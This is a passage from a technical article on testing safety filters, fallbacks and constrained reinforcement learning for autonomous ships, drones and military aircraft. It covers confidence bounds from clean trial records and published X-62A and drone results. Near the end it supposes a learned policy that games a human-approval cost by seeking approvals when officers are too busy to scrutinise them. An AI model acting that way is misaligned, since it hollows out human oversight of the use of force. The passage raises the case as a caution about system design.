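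The rule also has to specify what triggers the fallback. An empty list of actions, positive slack and a disagreement between sensors could all trigger it, but may need different responses. In the 10-metre channel, an error bound of 6 metres leaves no acceptable position, even if the vessel is exactly in the middle. That vessel should probably slow down and get a more accurate position estimate, whereas the boat in the current should use full power against it and call for help while still far from the rocks. Stopping, the obvious default for a ground robot, would let the current carry the boat towards the rocks and is impossible for a fixed-wing aircraft.

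Finally, the designer has to decide when the fallback returns control to the policy. If it did so as soon as one action was permitted, a slight change in the estimate could rule that action out again, and control could switch back and forth. The fallback should therefore keep control until the vehicle is safe by some margin. Evaluators need to test this handover separately, because a policy trained behind a working filter may never have seen the states in which it regains control.

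## What tests on ships and aircraft can show

A test of a policy, its filter and its fallback that records no violations is stronger evidence of safety when the trials are numerous and varied, but a full-scale ship or aircraft can complete only a few trials. In most publicly reported field tests, the vehicle also had a separate safety system or a human pilot, either of which may have prevented violations that the policy would have caused.

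### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a controller breaks its limit in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a violation is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean record would be less than one in twenty.

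Gadipudi and colleagues' robots completed 1,800 episodes without a collision, which therefore supports an upper bound of 0.17 per cent on the collision rate. For 21 flights without a violation, the exact formula gives a bound of about 13 per cent. Evaluators need about 30,000 trials without a violation to support a claim that violations occur in at most 1 trial in 10,000, which would take 82 years at one flight a day.

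If one trial ends in a violation, the 3 rises to about 4.7, and the same claim needs about 47,000 trials. If engineers respond by retraining the policy, the count restarts at zero because the earlier trials tested a different policy. The test can also reject a good policy. A controller with a true violation rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would complete 30,000 trials without a violation only about 22 per cent of the time.

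The bound holds only for the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose a vessel completes 1,800 harbour crossings in clear weather without a violation, and 5 per cent of its later crossings take place in fog. The trials contain no evidence about fog, so the vessel might break its limit on every foggy crossing. Its overall violation rate could be as high as 0.95 × 0.17 + 5, or about 5.2 per cent. Another 1,800 clear crossings without a violation would lower that figure only to 5.1 per cent.

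Trials that share conditions may not be independent either. If the vessel makes 100 crossings a day for 18 days, and each day's weather decides whether it stays safe, the evaluators have in effect observed 18 independent trials, and the bound is 15 per cent. Simulators can easily run more trials, but the bound then applies to the simulator, which may differ from the sea.

### Simulated ships and river drones

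In some published simulations, failures are so common that rare-event statistics are unnecessary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *COLERGs-constrained safe reinforcement learning for realising MASS's risk-informed collision avoidance decision making*, used a method called RA-SHRL to train a controller for an autonomous ship that meets several others, a case that Krasowski and Althoff's shield excludes. RA-SHRL uses hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides a task between higher-level and lower-level decisions. It adds critics that assess risk and reliability, and it uses the collision regulations to constrain what the policy learns.

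In the simulations, the controller met ships one after another and in groups. RA-SHRL's search efficiency was 40 per cent better than that of a deep Q-network, a standard unconstrained method, and 12 per cent better than that of CPO. It avoided collision in 91.3 per cent of attempts during training, so about one attempt in twelve failed. These attempts include some made while the policy was still learning, so the finished policy may do better. Establishing its failure rate would require a separate test with the policy fixed.

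Wang and Mahmoudian (2024) tested finished policies in *Vision-driven UAV River Following*. With funding from the US Office of Naval Research, they compared nine constrained algorithms with ordinary PPO on a simulated drone that follows a river using its camera. One network compresses each image and a mask marking the water into 16 numbers, which the policy uses to steer. The drone can earn a reward of up to 10 for covering the whole river.

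An episode ends at the first violation. Hitting a bridge or leaving the permitted space above the river incurs a cost of 1, and lesser faults, such as facing too far from the river's direction or making no progress, incur a cost of 0.2. Wang and Mahmoudian trained each algorithm three times on the medium map, for 200,000 steps each time, then ran 60 test episodes on each of three maps. The table gives average reward and cost for four of the ten algorithms.

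| Algorithm | Easy map: reward, cost | Medium map: reward, cost | Hard map: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 9.19, 0.09 | 5.22, 0.74 | 1.34, 0.84 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5.86, 0.32 | 3.81, 0.79 | 0.96, 0.65 |
| FOCOPS | 7.83, 0.15 | 6.30, 0.49 | 2.05, 0.79 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.06, 0.20 | 0.02, 0.27 | 0.04, 0.27 |

Wang and Mahmoudian conclude that FOCOPS offers the best balance of reward and safety. It beat unconstrained PPO on both measures on the medium and hard maps, but PPO did better on both on the easy map. PPO-Lagrangian did worse than PPO on both measures even on the medium map, where it had trained. One reason may be that a violation ends the episode and cuts off further reward, so training on reward alone already discourages violations. Wang and Mahmoudian also suggest that a multiplier with no upper limit may discourage exploration.

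Some of the low costs are misleading. SAC-Lagrangian's cost on the easy map was exactly 0.2 in every episode, so all 60 ended in a lesser fault, and its reward of 0.06 suggests the drone hardly moved. FOCOPS moved much further, but its average cost of 0.49 on the medium map implies that between 36 and 49 per cent of its episodes ended in a collision or with the drone outside its permitted space. Constrained learning, the only protection in this benchmark, did not keep the drone safe even on a familiar map. Wang and Mahmoudian also simplified training by making the simulated drone move exactly as commanded. A real drone would have to cope with wind and its own momentum.

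### Learned agents in a fighter aircraft

The best-known field tests used the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental controllers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme in which software agents fly close-range air combat exercises. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022. Agents from four developers flew against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons, and a safety pilot was on board. The programme manager reported no major issues, but said that some results differed from those in simulation. Shield AI, one of the developers, states in *Autonomy for the World* that its contribution involved extensive reinforcement learning.

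In September 2023, an agent flew against a crewed F-16 for the first time, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers retrained the agents daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight. The bound of 13 per cent for 21 clean flights does not apply here because it assumes a single unchanged controller, and some versions may have flown only once.

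Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the early simulations had no rule against the agents overloading the aircraft's structure, and the team added one before the live flights. The researchers also trained and tested the agents for compliance with flight limits, collision avoidance and combat training rules. Johns Hopkins APL built the software that connected the agents to the aircraft. This software included training rules and safety protocols, and APL monitored compliance with them before a later flight. It is unclear from these accounts whether a given rule was a penalty in the reward, a cost with a limit or a check in the connecting software.

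The aircraft also has an older safety system, which engineers first proved in the late 1990s. The Air Current, an aviation publication, reports that the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. The ACE team left this switching form of run-time assurance unchanged.

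DARPA stated that the agents did not violate the training rules, which codify pilots' safety and ethical norms. Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant at the time, made the same claim, as quoted in The Debrief, but said the aircraft's own safety features had been instrumental in letting the school accept more technical risk. Kohler adds that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. That does not show that the agents stayed within their limits unaided, because an automatic safety trip would also have ended an agent's control.

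The published accounts do not give the number of safety trips or the number of engagements. Without the number of engagements, an outsider cannot calculate an upper bound on the rate of training-rule violations. The programme manager also declined to say who won the dogfights, because the results are classified.

### A filter tested on its own

One set of flights on the same aircraft isolated the safety system. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter called Guardrails that enforces limits on altitude, acceleration and position. It uses a model of the aircraft to predict what would happen if a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, began now. The further the aircraft is from the edge of the region where this manoeuvre still works, the more control the pilot keeps. The filter sends the aircraft

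(1 − m) · (pilot's command) + m · (backup's command),

where m rises from 0 to 1 as the aircraft approaches that edge. If the pilot asks for 6 g, the backup asks for 1 g and m is 0.25, the aircraft receives a command for 4.75 g. This blend needs no optimisation in flight, unlike the barrier filters described earlier, and it avoids the abrupt change of control that a switch produces.

The Test Pilot School flew 14 test scenarios in five flights, and the filter kept the aircraft within every limit, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break one. With no failures in 14 trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 19 per cent. This bound is a poor summary of the tests because the team chose demanding scenarios instead of sampling from ordinary flying, and a deliberate attempt to cross a limit tests the filter much harder than an uneventful hour of flight.

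Guardrails supervised a human pilot in these flights, so they do not show how it would work with a learned policy. In a simulation reported in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew a detailed model of the X-62A. A separate barrier filter, after its designers tuned it, kept the aircraft from colliding or leaving its boundaries.

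### The 2026 flights

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) is the company's own account of Have Remy, a project in which students at the Test Pilot School helped develop an agent for evading simulated missiles. The agent trained on billions of simulated missions, then flew the X-62A through more than 100 test points, each a planned manoeuvre or set of conditions within a flight. Lockheed Martin describes the transfer from simulation as robust but gives no failure rate or count of violations. If 100 independent test points had all been free of failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 3 per cent per point.

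The account also mentions algorithms that monitor how closely the agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. They could warn evaluators when simulated results no longer apply, which might be more useful than flying many more test points. Lockheed Martin publishes no results for this monitoring and does not explain how the agent's limits worked. The Aviationist (2026) notes that the number and sequence of the flights are unclear, and that test pilots on board could disengage the agent.

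*Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (DefenseScoop, 2026) describes two further projects that the school ran in April 2026. In HAVE HEAT, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real training aircraft 27 times in eight flights. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs, so this one exposed an agent to the noise and errors of a real sensor. In HAVE HOLIDAYS, engineers evaluated updated safety constraints meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operator. The Air Force has announced only that this evaluation took place and has given no figures for how often the constraints intervened or failed.

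### Boats that adapt to damage and wind

DARPA's Learning Introspective Control programme (LINC) deals with vehicles whose behaviour changes unexpectedly, for example when a thruster fails. Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a controller that adapts to such changes as they happen. In late 2025, the team had a 1.5-metre uncrewed boat hold its position beside a 5-metre one, as ships do when they transfer supplies at sea. The team then introduced wind, thruster failures and simulated forces like those that pull nearby vessels together.

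A human operator alone kept the boat in its safe zone 63 per cent of the time. This rose to 82 per cent when the controller compensated for disturbances, and to 94 per cent when the operator only set targets such as speed and position. In this last mode, the boat also returned to safety after a disturbance 61 per cent faster than under manual control.

Time outside the safe zone fell from 37 to 6 per cent. But this is an average, and 6 per cent of an hour, or 3.6 minutes, could be many brief departures or one long drift towards the other vessel. Aurora does not publish the number of runs or how far the boat strayed. It also mentions no cost limit or constrained reinforcement learning, so the result supports only adaptive control under human direction.

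Transferring policies from simulation is harder with several boats at once. Crowley-Dolen's (2026) Boston University dissertation, *Tools and methods for learning in multi-agent maritime strategy games*, introduces a simulator and a process for moving policies from it to real boats that play capture-the-flag. Crowley-Dolen also tested and deployed an algorithm that learns from demonstrations, and developed a way to infer a reward from imperfect ones. According to the abstract, such work is scarce partly because there are too few suitable simulators. The abstract does not state what kept the boats apart or within bounds.

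The next table sets out what the public accounts credit with keeping each vehicle within its limits.

| Tests | Limits in the learned agent | Separate safety system | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, 2022–2023 | Safety and training rules, by an undisclosed method | Automatic safety trips | Safety pilots, ready to take over |
| Guardrails | No learned agent in flight | Barrier-based filter | Pilot gave the commands |
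| Have Remy | Not stated | Not stated | Test pilots, ready to take over |
| HAVE HOLIDAYS | Not stated | Updated constraints under evaluation | Safety pilot |
| LINC boats | None described | Adaptive controller, but no hard limit described | Operator steered or set targets |

The fourth row lists a safety pilot because New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* reports that every X-62A test flight carries one. None of these accounts reports that a Lagrange multiplier or a constrained policy update kept a real vehicle within a limit. Developers may have used such methods without publishing them, but the public evidence for constrained learning on military vehicles still comes from simulations and small machines such as remote-controlled cars.

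### Combining evidence from different tests

Flying 30,000 test missions with one version of a controller is impractical, so engineers divide the safety claim into parts to test separately. Suppose an aircraft breaks a limit only if the policy proposes an unsafe action and the filter then fails to correct it. If the policy makes no unsafe proposals in 300 flights, the rate of flights with one is at most about 1 per cent. If the filter corrects all 300 unsafe proposals in a separate test, its failure rate is also at most about 1 per cent. Multiplying these bounds gives a rate of limit violations of at most about 1 in 10,000 from 600 trials, with at least 90 per cent confidence that both bounds hold.

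The calculation is invalid if the same fault affects both parts. For instance, a false altitude reading can cause the policy to propose a descent and prevent the filter from recognising the danger. If false readings caused half of all unsafe proposals and the filter missed all of those, the combined rate could be 50 in 10,000. Evaluators therefore need hazard analysis to identify how each part can fail, as well as data on how often it has failed.

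A common method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts with the losses that must not happen and works back to the control actions that could cause them. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies it to a planned test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft in formation with another. The plan combined a run-time safety system with a safety pilot and enough space between the aircraft for a pilot to recover. It also required simulating each scenario beforehand and using the controller only inside the test range. According to the paper, these precautions cover only part of what an operational aircraft would require. An aircraft in service would not follow a planned scenario and, in many cases, would have no pilot.

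*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), funded by the US Army, adapts the hazard analysis method STPA to learned policies. The method needs adapting because a neural network goes straight from observation to action, without the separate parts that an analyst can examine in a conventional controller. Analysts have to divide the task into subtasks by hand, then identify how an action could cause harm in each by being absent, occurring in the wrong context, coming too early or late, or stopping too soon.

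The analysis belongs to a seven-step process:

1. Set the requirements.
2. Build the algorithm and the simulator.
3. Define the rewards, costs and safety requirements.
4. Train the policy.
5. Evaluate it.
6. Compare it with alternatives and decide whether it qualifies.
7. Integrate it into the full system and use it.

The team repeats the process for each algorithm, and experience in use leads to new requirements. In the evaluation step, the team deliberately adds sensor noise, delays inputs, removes information or alters the surroundings. In a demonstration with a simulated drone, the success rate was 100 per cent in the baseline condition, 90 per cent with a new type of obstacle and 55 per cent in heavy wind. Adding wind to the training raised the success rate in heavy wind to 95 per cent.

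The policy that never failed in the baseline test failed in nearly half of its windy runs, which illustrates why a clean baseline record is weak evidence. The presentation does not give the number of runs. All four percentages could come from as few as 20 runs each, and after a perfect score in 20 runs the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. The improvement from 55 to 95 per cent shows only that training can correct a problem the evaluators have found, and a team that had not thought to test in wind would have approved the original policy.

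Work on naval sensors faces the same difficulty. Murali, a safety engineer at Thales UK, discusses machine learning for ships' optical sensors in the talk *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026). The assurance framework it evaluates follows AMLAS, a method for building a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. The framework uses STPA to look for hazards from malfunctions and SOTIF to look for hazards from working equipment in an unsuitable environment, such as a camera that cannot see through fog.

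Murali's framework also requires stronger assurance as human involvement decreases. An operator who approves each action may catch an error, but equipment that is only supervised has to detect more of its own faults. The framework therefore includes health monitoring and watchdogs (independent checks that the software is still running properly). The published summary gives no results from applying the framework. Its order of priorities is still sensible, because more trials of a policy do little good if nobody has checked what happens when its camera fails.

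### What a cost cannot measure

Authorities also set requirements that cannot be checked by counting violations. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2023, requires the design of autonomous weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive and called for AI systems that respect the chain of command. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reports that the memorandum also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, first issued in 2024, sets out how defence projects should make AI dependable and who is responsible for it.

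The expected role of the human may be changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updated definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

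Some of the rules in the ACE flights, such as a minimum separation between aircraft, are easy to write as costs. Human judgement is not, because a cost c(s, a) depends on the state and the action, not on how someone reached the decision. Two engagements can have the same states and actions even though one officer weighed the evidence and the other approved the request without reading it.

A designer could add approval to the state and record a cost of 1 for every action that lacks it. The policy would then learn to obtain approvals, perhaps by making requests when the officer is too busy to question them. Requiring 30 seconds between request and approval would remove that shortcut, but an officer can wait 30 seconds without understanding the request. The meaning of "appropriate" also depends on the situation, whereas someone has to set a numerical cost limit in advance.

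Evaluators can still test whether human judgement works in practice by inserting wrong recommendations into an exercise and counting how many the officers reject. If the officers rejected all of 20 wrong recommendations, the upper bound on the share they miss would be 14 per cent, subject to the same conditions as any other trial. Officers who expect planted errors would probably check more carefully than they would late in a long watch, with a system that had been right for months.
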